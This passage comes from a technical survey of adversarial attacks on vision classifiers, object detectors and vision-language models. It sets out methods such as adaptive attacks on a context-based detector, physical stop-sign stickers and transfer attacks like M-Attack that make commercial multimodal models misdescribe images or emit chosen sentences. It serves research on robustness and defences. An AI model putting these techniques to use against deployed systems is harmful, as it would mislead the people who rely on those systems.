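| Capsules | 99% | 0% | 100% | 19% |
| Convolutional, winning class only | 100% | 0% | 100% | 28% |
| Convolutional, all units | 100% | 0% | 100% | 63% |

Redrawing the image from the winning class made more difference than using capsules. The convolutional network that redrew images this way came within 9 points of the capsule network, and all three networks detected every successful PGD attack. The check worked less well on colour photographs of house numbers, where pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two images look.

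None of these attacks took the check into account. Qin and colleagues then designed an attack to produce both a wrong label and a small redrawing error. It produced images that passed the check, but it changed the label less often than the ordinary attack, and capsule networks resisted it better than convolutional ones. It worked best when the original digit already looked like the target class. Many of the successful images had come to resemble that class, so a person might also have given them the new label. *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) had reported the same pattern for an earlier version of the check.

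If an attacker can change the label only by turning a 4 into a picture of a 9, the defence has worked about as well as it could, because the parts have changed too and the classifier is right to change its answer. However, this was easier to achieve on digits, where a budget of 0.3 is enough to draw visible new strokes. At 8/255, an attacker can't draw a convincing beak on a photograph of a bicycle. To work equally well on photographs, the check would have to stop nearly all such attacks, and Qin and colleagues' results don't show that it would.

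Later work also casts doubt on whether poses make capsule networks robust. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) examined five components of capsule networks separately. They found that robustness can be reduced by the two components that deal most directly with arrangement, which are routing and the step that predicts one pose from another. A simple convolutional network did better overall. The tests covered shifted or distorted images, overlapping digits and the meaning of the learned features, but not adversarial perturbations. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023), from the same line of research, cites a finding that all the routing methods proposed by then performed worse than uniform or random routing. If random connections do as well as connections based on agreement, agreement between poses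 is unlikely to explain whatever robustness capsule networks have.

### Objects that belong together

Objects are also arranged relative to one another. A stop sign often stands near a zebra crossing, where a speed-limit sign would be unusual. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), by a different group from ROCK's, uses such patterns in a check called SCEME. It protects Faster R-CNN, a network that proposes regions of a picture and then labels each one.

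SCEME uses four kinds of context. Regions on the same object should have the same label. Objects should fit with one another in kind, position and scale, and should also fit the background around them and the scene as a whole. A network passes information between the regions and produces a context profile for each one, which is a list of numbers describing the region's appearance and how the other regions affected it.

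For each class, SCEME also has an auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Each auto-encoder learns only from the profiles of unattacked objects that Faster R-CNN assigned to its class, so it reconstructs unfamiliar profiles badly. If an attack makes Faster R-CNN label a stop sign "speed limit", SCEME runs the sign's profile through the speed-limit auto-encoder and raises an alarm if the reconstruction error is too large.

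SCEME's AUC was above 0.95 in most tests, at least 20% better than a leading method that ignored context. The attacker knew everything about Faster R-CNN but changed only one object and didn't try to evade SCEME. It's also unclear how much of the result comes from context, because the profile includes the region's own appearance. A stop sign mislabeled as a speed-limit sign could cause an alarm just because it doesn't look like one.

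Yin, Li and colleagues, in *ADC*, then attacked SCEME itself. (Several of them had helped to design it.) Their attack has three steps:

1. It perturbs the image until Faster R-CNN gives the target object the wrong label and all other objects their correct ones.
2. It leaves the image alone and adjusts the context profiles slightly, so that the auto-encoders can restore them well.
3. It perturbs the image again, so that Faster R-CNN produces the adjusted profiles and still gives the wrong label.

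The total perturbation stays within ε = 10. Yin and colleagues report how often the attack fooled Faster R-CNN and what share of those attacks also evaded SCEME, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all attempts that achieved both:

| Goal | VOC, ignoring SCEME | VOC, adaptive | COCO, ignoring SCEME | COCO, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give an object the wrong label | 19% | 80% | 11% | 73% |
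| Hide an object | 30% | 86% | 11% | 69% |
| Make a false object appear | 39% | 66% | 15% | 57% |

The attacker didn't need SCEME's weights or training data. When Yin and colleagues computed the perturbations on a copy of SCEME that they had trained on other images, 81% of attempts to mislabel an object still succeeded on VOC, a standard collection of photographs for object detection.

In one example, the attack turned a car into a television, and Faster R-CNN also detected a table in the car park. In another, a car became a bicycle and a person appeared on top of it. The attacker hadn't specified the table or the person; both came from the search for profiles that the auto-encoders would accept. The scene became consistent because the attacker could also alter the evidence for the other objects in the scene.

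Context made the attack somewhat harder. When the attacker didn't have to evade SCEME, 97% of attempts to mislabel an object in VOC fooled Faster R-CNN, so the check stopped some attacks that would otherwise have worked. Success also tended to fall as the number of objects in a picture rose, presumably because the attacker had to keep more of them consistent.

When Yin and colleagues allowed changes only inside the target object's box, the share of attempts that both mislabelled an object and evaded SCEME fell further, from 80% to 59%, and the share that created a false object fell from 66% to 33%. Someone who can put a sticker on a stop sign but can't repaint the zebra crossing faces a similar restriction, although the perturbations tested here were digital. The surrounding scene then plays a similar role to the LiDAR scan, but a weaker one, because SCEME's profile of the sign still depends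 partly on pixels the attacker controls.

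## What survives when the attacker may make large changes?

At a budget of 8/255, a bicycle's wheels and saddle stay visible mainly because the attacker can't change any pixel value by much. An attacker who isn't bound by a norm can put stickers on the frame, recolour the whole picture or lay the bicycle on its side. We then need some other rule for judging whether the picture still shows the same object, and which properties are preserved depends on the rule we choose.

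### What counts as the same object

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that researchers should take these rules from attacks on real systems. They sort attackers by what they may submit:

| Rule | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given picture with changes nobody can detect | None found |
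| Content-preserving perturbation | A given picture, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face recognition and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain kind of content | Spam |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks the owner's face |

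"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" looked for a real system whose attacker would need to make undetectable changes and found none. For example, someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture oddly or add a border, because viewers will put up with these changes as long as they can see the fight.

A content-preserving attacker must keep the same object in the picture, so a photograph of your bicycle must still show your bicycle. A content-constrained attacker only needs to show an object of the required kind, and could submit a photograph of a different bicycle, taken from the front, with different parts visible.

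Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, write the condition as

Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x)

where Ω stands for human vision and F for the classifier. If Ω returns only the object's name, the condition protects a part only when losing it would change the name. An unaltered photograph that the classifier gets wrong also qualifies, as an adversarial example with zero perturbation.

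Gilmer and colleagues call submitting unmodified photographs the "test set attack", and point out that a defence that lowers clean accuracy makes it easier. Random CIFAR-10 photographs would fool Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network more than twice as often as their normally trained one.

Gilmer and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand l∞ changes of up to 0.3. Nobody had broken it within that limit. They left every bright pixel and every pixel within two steps of one unchanged, and changed the rest of the background as much as they liked. Each digit's strokes therefore stayed exactly the same, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%.

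They also drew a single line at a random angle across each digit. This attack required no knowledge of the network and caused an error after a median of six attempts. It preserves the digit's parts less strictly, because the added line is itself a stroke and could make a 1 look like a 7.

### Patches and stickers

In *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017), the attacker replaces part of the scene and doesn't need to know what else is in it. The patch p is the solution to

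maximise the average of log Pr(target class | A(p, x, l, t))

where A pastes the patch into image x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. The average runs over many images, locations and transformations, so the result should work almost anywhere.

Brown and colleagues printed a patch designed to make image classifiers output "toaster" and laid it on a table beside a banana. A network that had classified the scene as "banana" with 97% confidence now classified it as "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana itself was untouched. In tests on random photographs, the patches worked far better than a same-sized picture of a real toaster.

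Brown and colleagues think the patch works because a classifier must output one label for a scene with several objects, and so learns to label the most conspicuous one. They expect a network that labels each object or region separately to label the patch a toaster and everything else correctly. If so, a part detector would still find the banana, and a consistency check would have a good chance of detecting the attack, unless the attacker had designed the patch to fool the part detector too.

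A patch can also hide object parts that were meant to stay intact. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a square patch covering a tenth of the area is 71 pixels wide, enough to hide a 57-pixel saddle. Brown and colleagues' patch had to fill a large share of the picture to fool a phone app they hadn't trained it against, so an attacker without access to the model may need a patch large enough to hide parts.

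Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put the perturbation on the object itself. Their method for a stop sign has three steps:

1. It computes a perturbation over the whole sign, with a penalty on the sum of absolute changes. This concentrates the changes in the areas where the classifier is most vulnerable.
2. It restricts the perturbation to shapes like graffiti in those areas and computes it again. The new perturbation has to work across photographs from many distances and angles, and there is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce.
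3. The attacker prints the result, cuts it out and sticks it on the sign.

Black and white stickers made the classifier assign the attacker's chosen label in all the laboratory photographs and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. On a second classifier, the stickers worked in 80% of stationary tests and 87.5% of video frames. A single sticker also made a general ImageNet classifier label a microwave as a phone.

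The stickers didn't change the stop sign's octagonal outline or its place on the pole, so they didn't disturb the LiDAR shape test of Chandrasekaran and colleagues. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), another team found that these stickers didn't fool object detectors, but Eykholt and colleagues report that they later extended their method to attack the YOLO detector.

Physical attacks face problems that don't arise when editing a file. Cameras may not register very faint changes, and the attacker can't control what is behind the sign. *Adversarial camera stickers* describes an attack that puts a sticker with dots on the camera. This leaves every object in the scene unchanged, but the attacker needs access to the camera.

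*PatchCleanser* (2021) contrasts Brown and colleagues' physical, printed patches with LaVAN, an attack that pastes its patch into the image file. Both attackers know the classifier's internals, whereas a later method, PatchAttack, finds patches by trial and error.

### Treating a patch as an obstacle

A person who sees a sticker on a bicycle treats it as something in front of the bicycle. Compositional networks are designed to do the same. They model an object as parts in expected positions, and they can also treat any position as covered by something else.

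Consider a simplified version with 100 positions on the object. A class gains 2 points wherever the expected part is present. Wherever it isn't, the network declares the position covered and subtracts 1 point. An attacker then covers n positions of a bicycle with a patch that perfectly imitates the parts of a toaster:

bicycle score = 2(100 − n) − n = 200 − 3n

toaster score = 2n − (100 − n) = 3n − 100

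The toaster label wins only if n is greater than 50, so the patch has to cover more than half of the bicycle. The limit of 2 points per position provides this protection. A patch can fool an ordinary network because a small area can produce extreme values that outweigh the rest of the picture. Sitawarin and colleagues' grid model limits the influence of each pixel in a similar way.

The calculation assumes that the patch affects only the positions it covers. In a real network, each internal feature depends on a wide area of the image, so a patch also disturbs positions around it. The limit also doesn't apply to a faint perturbation over the whole picture. Sabour and colleagues showed that such a perturbation can make a network's internal features resemble those of another object, and here it could replace the evidence for a bicycle at all 100 positions.

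### New colours and textures

Hosseini and Poovendran reasoned that people name objects by shape more than by colour, so an attacker should be free to change the colours. They describe each pixel by its hue, its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value (the largest of its red, green and blue numbers). Their attack shifts the hue of every pixel by one random amount and the saturation by another, but leaves the value unchanged. It tries up to 1,000 combinations of shifts, starting with small changes in saturation, until the classifier mislabels the image.

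| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on colour-shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, normal training | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16, also trained on colour-shifted images | 89.9% | 69.1% |

Adversarial training with small perturbations hardly helped. Training on shifted colours helped a lot, but Hosseini and Poovendran expect the resulting network to remain vulnerable to other changes of this kind.

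Keeping the value doesn't always keep the parts. Suppose a red saddle (200, 0, 0) is in front of a light grey wall (200, 200, 200). Both have a value of 200. If the attack removes all the saturation, the saddle becomes (200, 200, 200) too, and disappears. The attack tries such extreme settings last, but the constraint doesn't rule them out.

Colour can also determine the right label. In CIFAR-10, which has broad classes such as ships and frogs, a frog recoloured blue is still a frog. But a lemon with a shifted hue may look like a lime, and a classifier that labels it "lime" may be right.

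Later methods choose the new colours more carefully. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) gives each region of the picture colours that are realistic for that kind of object. An earlier method, ColorFool, treats people, sky, water and plants as sensitive because viewers notice odd colours there. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) describes ReColorAdv, which applies one learned rule for changing colours to every pixel. Other attacks, such as the one *Natural Color Fool* calls advCam, change the texture, for example by making a traffic sign look rusty.

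In *Structure Matters*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues design an attack to preserve structure directly. In each colour channel, it changes all pixels of almost exactly the same value by the same amount. For a CIFAR-10 image, that leaves 765 numbers to choose instead of 3,072. In exchange, they allow changes of up to 20 units in 255 rather than 8. They argue that the pictures still look natural and give example images as evidence.

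Under this rule, equal pixels stay equal, but the attack can also make different pixels equal. If a grey saddle has a value of 100 and the wall behind it 130, the attack can raise the saddle by 15 and lower the wall by 15, and the saddle disappears. It can also draw new edges on a smooth surface by lowering pixels with a value of 100 by 20 and raising those with a value of 101 by 20. Dividing the values more coarsely, into say ten ranges, would avoid many of these false edges, but the saddle could still merge with the wall.

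Peng and colleagues report that their attack's transferability on CIFAR-10 is 28.5% higher than PGD's. They define transferability as one divided by the average gap between the accuracy of the network they attacked and that of the other networks. This measures how consistent an attack is across networks, so an attack that failed equally on all of them would get an infinite score. The accuracy figures are more informative. A digit classifier adversarially trained on perturbations of up to 0.4 kept 54% accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.5 computed on another network.

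### Warps, rotations and unusual poses

Norms greatly overstate the visible effect of movement. Nobody will notice if an attacker shifts a photograph by one pixel, but the shift changes pixel values by 0.3 along an edge with a contrast of 0.3. That is about 77/255, nearly ten times the usual l∞ budget.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, therefore move pixels instead of changing their values. Each pixel p of the new image takes its colour from a point in the old image that is Δu(p) pixels across and Δv(p) pixels down. If the point lies between pixels, the colour is a weighted average of the four nearest ones. The attacker chooses the displacements that minimise

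L_adv + τ · Σ √( (Δu(p) − Δu(q))² + (Δv(p) − Δv(q))² )

where the sum runs over neighbouring pixels p and q. The first term pushes the label toward the target class. The second makes it expensive for neighbours to move differently.

On CIFAR-10, the attack made a small network give the chosen wrong label 99.6% of the time, and a network about a hundred times larger do so 98.8% of the time. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), people in Xiao and colleagues' study found the warped images more similar to the originals than were images from two attacks that change pixel values.

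The penalty discourages large, separate movements of an object's parts. Moving the whole photograph by three pixels incurs no penalty, because neighbouring pixels move together. If only a square saddle of 57 by 57 pixels moves that far, the penalty is 3 for each of the 228 pairs of neighbouring pixels along its border, or 684 in total.

But the penalty doesn't make the warp smooth. Along a row of pixels, a displacement that rises from 0 to 3 adds 3 to the penalty whether it rises over ten pixels or all at once. This may explain why attacks of this type in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) mostly rearranged pixels within small regions and didn't transform the object's shape, whatever the weight of the penalty. The parts would then keep their outlines and positions, and the attack would work by scrambling fine texture.

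Rotation moves all of an object's parts together. If an attacker turns the bicycle photograph by 10 degrees, a wheel 80 pixels from the centre moves about 14 pixels but stays the same distance from the saddle. Hosseini and Poovendran cite work in which rotations and shifts fooled convolutional networks, but object that the tilted objects and black borders can look unnatural. Such images still satisfy a rule about parts, as long as no part falls outside the frame.

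Whether the arrangement survives depends on how a system describes it. ROCK's rules specify only which parts touch, so a rotated image still satisfies them if the network still recognises the parts. Sitawarin and colleagues' box model records the centre, width and height of each part, so a quarter turn would change its description of a bicycle by making the wide "wheel" box tall and narrow.

An attacker can also turn the real object. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of knocking over a stop sign, which they consider much easier than designing stickers and which requires no knowledge of machine learning. The sign keeps all its parts, but some may no longer be visible in the picture. A sign 60 pixels wide when seen face-on shrinks to about 10 pixels in one direction when turned 80 degrees. Its letters become unreadable, so a part detector that misses them isn't wrong about the picture.

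### Edits with generative models

A generative model is a network that produces images, usually from a short list of numbers called a latent code. An attacker can encode a photograph, change the code and decode the result. A small change to the code can alter thousands of pixels, for example by giving someone a different hair colour. The person's eyes, nose and mouth stay in place, although adding glasses or a beard would change which parts are present.

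Many recent attacks use diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from noise and removing it step by step. *SCOOTER* tests three of them. To keep the layout fixed, DiffAttack uses the diffusion model's record of how image regions relate to one another. AdvPP balances getting a wrong label against staying close to the original's meaning. ACA searches among the latent codes of plausible images for one whose image the classifier mislabels.

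The attacks altered different things. DiffAttack mostly changed edges in the background, made some textures unnaturally smooth, and garbled written text. AdvPP sharpened edges slightly and deformed things in the background. ACA produced entirely new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals, often with an abstract version of the main object. ACA might turn a bicycle into a different bicycle, so its parts could have changed completely even if people still called it a bicycle.

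The table compares what each family of attacks should preserve. The entries are inferred from how the attacks work, because hardly any of these experiments checked the object parts directly.

| Family | Part identity | Part shape | Arrangement | Colour or texture | What the attacker alters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch or sticker | Kept unless covered | Kept unless covered | Kept | Changed under the patch | Object, scene or image file |
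| Colour shift | Usually kept | Lost where only colour marks the edge | Kept | Colour changes | Image file |
| Texture transfer | Usually kept | Mostly kept | Kept | Texture changes | Image file or the object's surface |
| Structure-preserving shift | Usually kept | Weak edges can vanish | Kept | Both can change | Image file |
| Warp | Kept | Slightly distorted | Nearly kept | Fine texture can change | Image file |
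| Rotation or shift | Kept inside the frame | Kept | Kept relative to other parts | Kept | Image file or camera position |
| Unusual pose | Some parts hidden | Changes in the picture | Changes in the picture | Lighting can change | Object or camera position |
| Attribute edit | Depends on the attribute | Depends on the attribute | Usually kept | Often changes | Image file |
| Diffusion edit | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Often changes | Image file |

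A colour shift that changes every pixel, including those in the sky, needs access to the image file, although someone could change a bicycle's colour by repainting it.

### How researchers check the meaning

When no norm limits the change, researchers need another way to show that an altered image is still a valid test. *SCOOTER* formally defines such a test by three conditions. Most people must give the altered image the same label as the original, the classifier must give it a different one, and people's average rating of how real it looks must stay within a set tolerance.

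The study measured the last two. Each of 346 participants rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The attacks targeted an ImageNet classifier adversarially trained at 4/255.

| Attack | Type | Success rate | Rating, altered images | Rating, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Poovendran | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
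| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

Even AdvPP, the least noticeable and least successful attack, fell well outside the tolerance of 0.2 points. Hosseini and Poovendran's attack was far less successful here than against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, so the damage from a colour shift depends heavily on the classifier and the images.

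These ratings don't measure whether the object survived. A bicycle with a purple frame against a green sky would score close to −2 with every part intact, and a flawless picture of a motorbike would score close to +2 even if the original showed a bicycle. To test the first condition, the researchers would have had to ask people what the pictures showed. *SCOOTER* lists some attack papers that don't evaluate image quality at all, including Hosseini and Poovendran's and one by Joshi and colleagues on attribute edits.

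Automatic scores take less effort to obtain than human judgements but often differ from them. The Fréchet distance, for example, compares the internal features that a network computes for two sets of images. Natural Color Fool had by far the best score of the six attacks (147, where lower is better) and AdvPP the worst (1,865), the reverse of what people thought. Sample size may explain part of the disagreement, because the distance tends to be larger for small sets, and AdvPP had produced only about 240 successful images, compared with about 2,700 for Natural Color Fool. The Fréchet distance also compares whole collections, so it can't detect a missing part in a single image, such as a bicycle's saddle.

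Scores for single images did only a little better. The most consistent of the 15 scores rarely correlated above 0.3 with people's ratings. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o flagged about 90% of the altered images from four of the attacks, but only 61% from ACA and 29% from AdvPP.

*SPAT* (Swain, Kumar and colleagues) relies on LPIPS, which compares the internal features of two images in a convolutional network and was designed to match human judgements of similarity. LPIPS has two weaknesses as a test of whether object parts survive. First, it averages over the whole image, so removing a 57-pixel saddle, which covers about 6% of a 224-pixel picture, may affect the score less than a slight change everywhere. Second, LPIPS is itself a neural network, so an attacker who minimises it may find changes that people notice but that barely affect the score.

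Swain and colleagues also address a more basic problem. Their attack changes an image's latent code, and if it changes the code too much, the decoded picture actually belongs to another class. If a bicycle turns into a motorbike, "motorbike" is the correct answer, but a program that compares the classifier's answer with the original label will count it as a successful attack. Of the four earlier papers on such attacks that Swain and colleagues reviewed, three didn't mention the problem.

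Their solution is to train the encoder to separate the classes, so that a small change to the code is less likely to reach another class, although it still can. They set the length of the code equal to the number of classes, which is ten for CIFAR-10, and ten numbers can hardly record the shape and position of every part. The decoded picture may therefore show the right kind of object with different parts.

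Sometimes a very small part determines the label. If an attacker changes the 3 on a 30 speed-limit sign into an 8, the plate, the pole and the red ring all survive, and most similarity scores would barely change. But the sign now shows a limit of 80, so a classifier that reads 80 is correct.

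## Can one perturbation change a vision-language model's account of both label and parts?

UnMask needs a part detector that researchers trained on thousands of hand-drawn masks. A vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and answers in words, might replace that detector. A defender could ask it "What is this?" and then "Does it have wheels?" or "Does it have a beak?", and treat a mismatch between the label and the parts as a sign of attack. But the model draws both answers from one internal description of the picture, so an attacker who changes that description may change both at once.

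### One encoder behind every answer

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, describe how most vision-language models work. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers called features. A small connecting network converts these into a form that a language model can process alongside words. The language model then produces an answer from the converted features and the question, without receiving the pixels. Many models use the image encoder from CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. CLIP was trained to give pictures and their matching captions similar features.

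Sabour and colleagues altered a photograph so that its internal features in older classifiers resembled those of another photograph. If an attacker could give the bicycle photograph exactly the same features as a bird photograph in a vision-language model's encoder, the model would answer every question as it does for the bird photograph. It would label the image "bird" and output "yes" when asked if there is a beak and "no" when asked if there are wheels, so asking more questions would not help the defender.

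An attacker can't usually match the features exactly, but a close match also affects every answer. CLIP can label a picture by itself, by comparing the picture's features with those of texts such as "a photo of a bird" and choosing the text with the highest cosine similarity. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, prove a bound on how much this similarity can differ between two versions of an encoder. The same inequality holds for any two feature vectors u and w and any text vector v:

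|cos(u, v) − cos(w, v)| ≤ 2‖u − w‖ / max(‖u‖, ‖w‖)

If the distance between the feature vectors of the attacked bicycle image and the bird image is 5% of the longer vector's length, any text's scores for the two images differ by at most 0.1. This limit is the same whether the text mentions a bird, a beak or a wheel, and it doesn't depend on the number of parts.

The bound applies to CLIP's single summary vector for a picture. Models such as LLaVA, an open model that connects CLIP to the language model Vicuna, can use a separate vector for each patch of the picture. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. An attacker who matches only the summary vector might leave the vectors for the patches over the wheels largely unchanged, and the model could then output "bird" and still report that the picture shows wheels.

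Jia and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for matching mainly the summary. Their attack also matches the patch vectors. It groups them into clusters and pairs the attacked picture's clusters with a target picture's so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, relaxing the pairing for clusters that have no good counterpart. They report that it beats earlier attacks on open and closed models, but they test descriptions of the picture, not answers about its parts.

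### Attackers who have the encoder

A white-box attacker can compute gradients from the answer back to the pixels. Schlarmann and colleagues did this with LLaVA-1.5 on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. With ε = 2/255, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 2.9%, and with ε = 4/255 it fell to 0%.

They also tried to make the model output an exact sentence. They chose six target texts, such as advice to sell stocks, and attacked 25 photographs with each. All 150 attempts succeeded at ε = 2/255, a perturbation size they describe as completely imperceptible.

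An attacker may not need access to the victim's language model. OpenFlamingo, another open model, uses the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA but a different language model and different connecting layers. Perturbations computed on OpenFlamingo at ε = 4/255 reduced LLaVA's CIDEr captioning score from 115.5 on clean images to 25.5. (CIDEr measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100.) Perturbations computed on LLaVA reduced OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3.

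These results show how much damage an attacker can do through a shared encoder, but not that one perturbation can make a whole set of answers consistent. The attacks on VQAv2 used the correct answers to the questions as labels, and the targeted attacks tried to make the model output one fixed sentence. An attack that fools the model on "What is this?" may or may not also change its answer about the object's wheels.

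### Attackers who rely on transfer

Companies don't publish the encoders of their commercial models, so an outside attacker has to compute the perturbation on other encoders and hope that it also works on the commercial model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made this work surprisingly well in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. Their method, M-Attack, takes a source photograph and a target photograph of something else. At each of 300 steps, it crops a random region covering at least half of the source, enlarges it to full size, and changes its pixels to bring its features closer to those of the target. It averages over three CLIP encoders so that the perturbation doesn't depend on the peculiarities of any one.

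To measure success, the researchers had the victim model describe the attacked picture and the target picture, then had another language model score the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score above 0.3 counted as a success. They instructed the scoring model to ignore fine details and to give 0.3 to 0.5 when the descriptions differed but shared a general theme. They also labelled each target with keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and counted how many appeared in the description of the attacked picture. The table gives the results for 100 images.

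| Budget | GPT-4o, success | GPT-4o, half the keywords | GPT-4o, all keywords | Gemini 2.0, success | Claude 3.5, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 16% | 3% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 50% | 12% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 54% | 13% | 78% | 29% |

At the largest budget, GPT-4o's descriptions nearly always matched the target's general theme but contained all of the target's keywords only 13% of the time. In a larger test with 1,000 images, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o was 86.8% at the usual threshold of 0.3, 39.9% at 0.7 and 5.6% at 0.9. The attack therefore transfers the main subject more reliably than the details.

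This gives a defender some hope, but less than one might infer from the figures. A description of the real target photograph might also omit a keyword, so 13% should be compared with the rate for unattacked targets, not with 100%. The keywords also describe the scene rather than an object's parts, and a description that omits the cake may not mention the bicycle's wheels either. A consistency check depends on the original parts appearing in the answers, which neither measure counts.

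Reasoning gave little protection against M-Attack, which succeeded on 94% of images against OpenAI's reasoning model o1, about the same as against GPT-4o. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning happens only in text, while reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts have similar vision components. If so, a model that checks whether an object's parts fit its label is still reasoning from the altered features.

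Newer models remain vulnerable, though the trend varies between companies. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, report success rates for M-Attack and an improved version:

| Attack | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 85% | 40% | 40% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 97% | 60% | 61% |

The original attack was much less successful on the two GPT-6 models than on GPT-4o, but far more successful on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude 3.5.

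The improvement comes from the way vision transformers cut the picture into a fixed grid of patches. Shifting a crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch, and Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients from successive crops were almost orthogonal, even when the crops overlapped heavily. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from several crops at each step. This preserves the direction that all the crops share and, if their errors are unrelated, reduces the variance of the error to 1/K of its original value for K crops, so ten crops cut it by 90%.

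Attacks that only try to spoil the description also still work. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that two earlier methods succeeded 53.3% and 63.7% of the time on GPT-5.4, compared with 45.7% and 64.3% on GPT-4o. But it finds that direct transfer works less well against commercial models than against open ones, because the commercial models' encoders differ more from the attacker's.

### Encoders trained to resist attack

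Since all the answers depend on the encoder, a defender can try to protect them all by making the encoder robust. An older method, TeCoA, adversarially trains CLIP's image encoder to give ImageNet photographs the right labels. Schlarmann and colleagues' method, FARE, uses no labels. It trains a new encoder φ to minimise

max over permitted δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ_original(x)‖²

After the training, the features of an attacked bicycle image should stay close to those the original CLIP gives the unattacked image. This protects all the information in the features, including information about parts, and the rest of the vision-language model can stay unchanged. The training took about 0.2% of the computation used for CLIP's original training.

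The table compares encoders, with all scores in percent. "Questions" is LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2, and "labels" is CLIP's average accuracy when it labels the pictures in 13 image collections itself. "Objects" is the F1 score for answering whether a named object is present in an unattacked picture.

| Encoder | Questions, clean | Questions, ε = 4/255 | Labels, clean | Labels, ε = 4/255 | Objects, clean |
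|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.5 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 84.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 63.2 | 31.7 | 54.2 | 31.9 | 72.2 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.7 | 23.0 | 67.0 | 20.5 | 80.8 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 68.3 | 30.5 | 61.1 | 32.4 | 76.3 |

FARE is clearly better on clean images, but the two methods are about equally robust. Both encoders trained at ε = 4/255 kept 40% of their clean captioning score when attacked at the same strength, so there is little sign that training without labels protects details better against attacks. The "objects" column is also a bad sign for a check on parts, because a model that is more often wrong about which objects are present will probably also make more mistakes about wheels and beaks, and raise more false alarms.

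The robust encoders did much better at preventing the attacker from controlling the output. With either encoder trained at 4/255, none of the 150 attempts to produce a chosen sentence succeeded at ε = 4/255, even with 10,000 steps each. An attacker needs this kind of control to pass a consistency check, because random errors about parts are unlikely to match the false label. However, the target sentences were unrelated to the pictures. Making the model describe a bicycle as a motorbike, with a motorbike's parts, may take a much smaller change to the features than making it respond to a picture of a train with financial advice.

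Larger robust encoders seem to help further. In one test from *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), a model with a large robust encoder scored 68.0 on clean images and 52.1 at ε = 4/255, while FARE scored 66.7 and 42.5. Adding the original CLIP alongside the robust encoder raised the clean score to 76.3 but cut the score under attack to 32.6, slightly below the 34.8 of CLIP alone. A second encoder doesn't protect the model if the language model combines the features of both and the attacker can corrupt the weaker one. The attacks in this test were probably not very strong, since Schlarmann and colleagues' attacks reduced the original CLIP's scores to almost zero on every benchmark.

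Newer work still shows a trade-off between robustness and clean performance. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares encoders in LLaVA-1.5. One encoder's average captioning score fell from 100.3 on clean images to 9.6 at ε = 4/255, while another's fell from 87.6 to 55.0. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) proposes guiding adversarial training with good captions instead of class names. Captions can mention parts and colours, so this might protect details that class names leave out.

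### Asking more than one question

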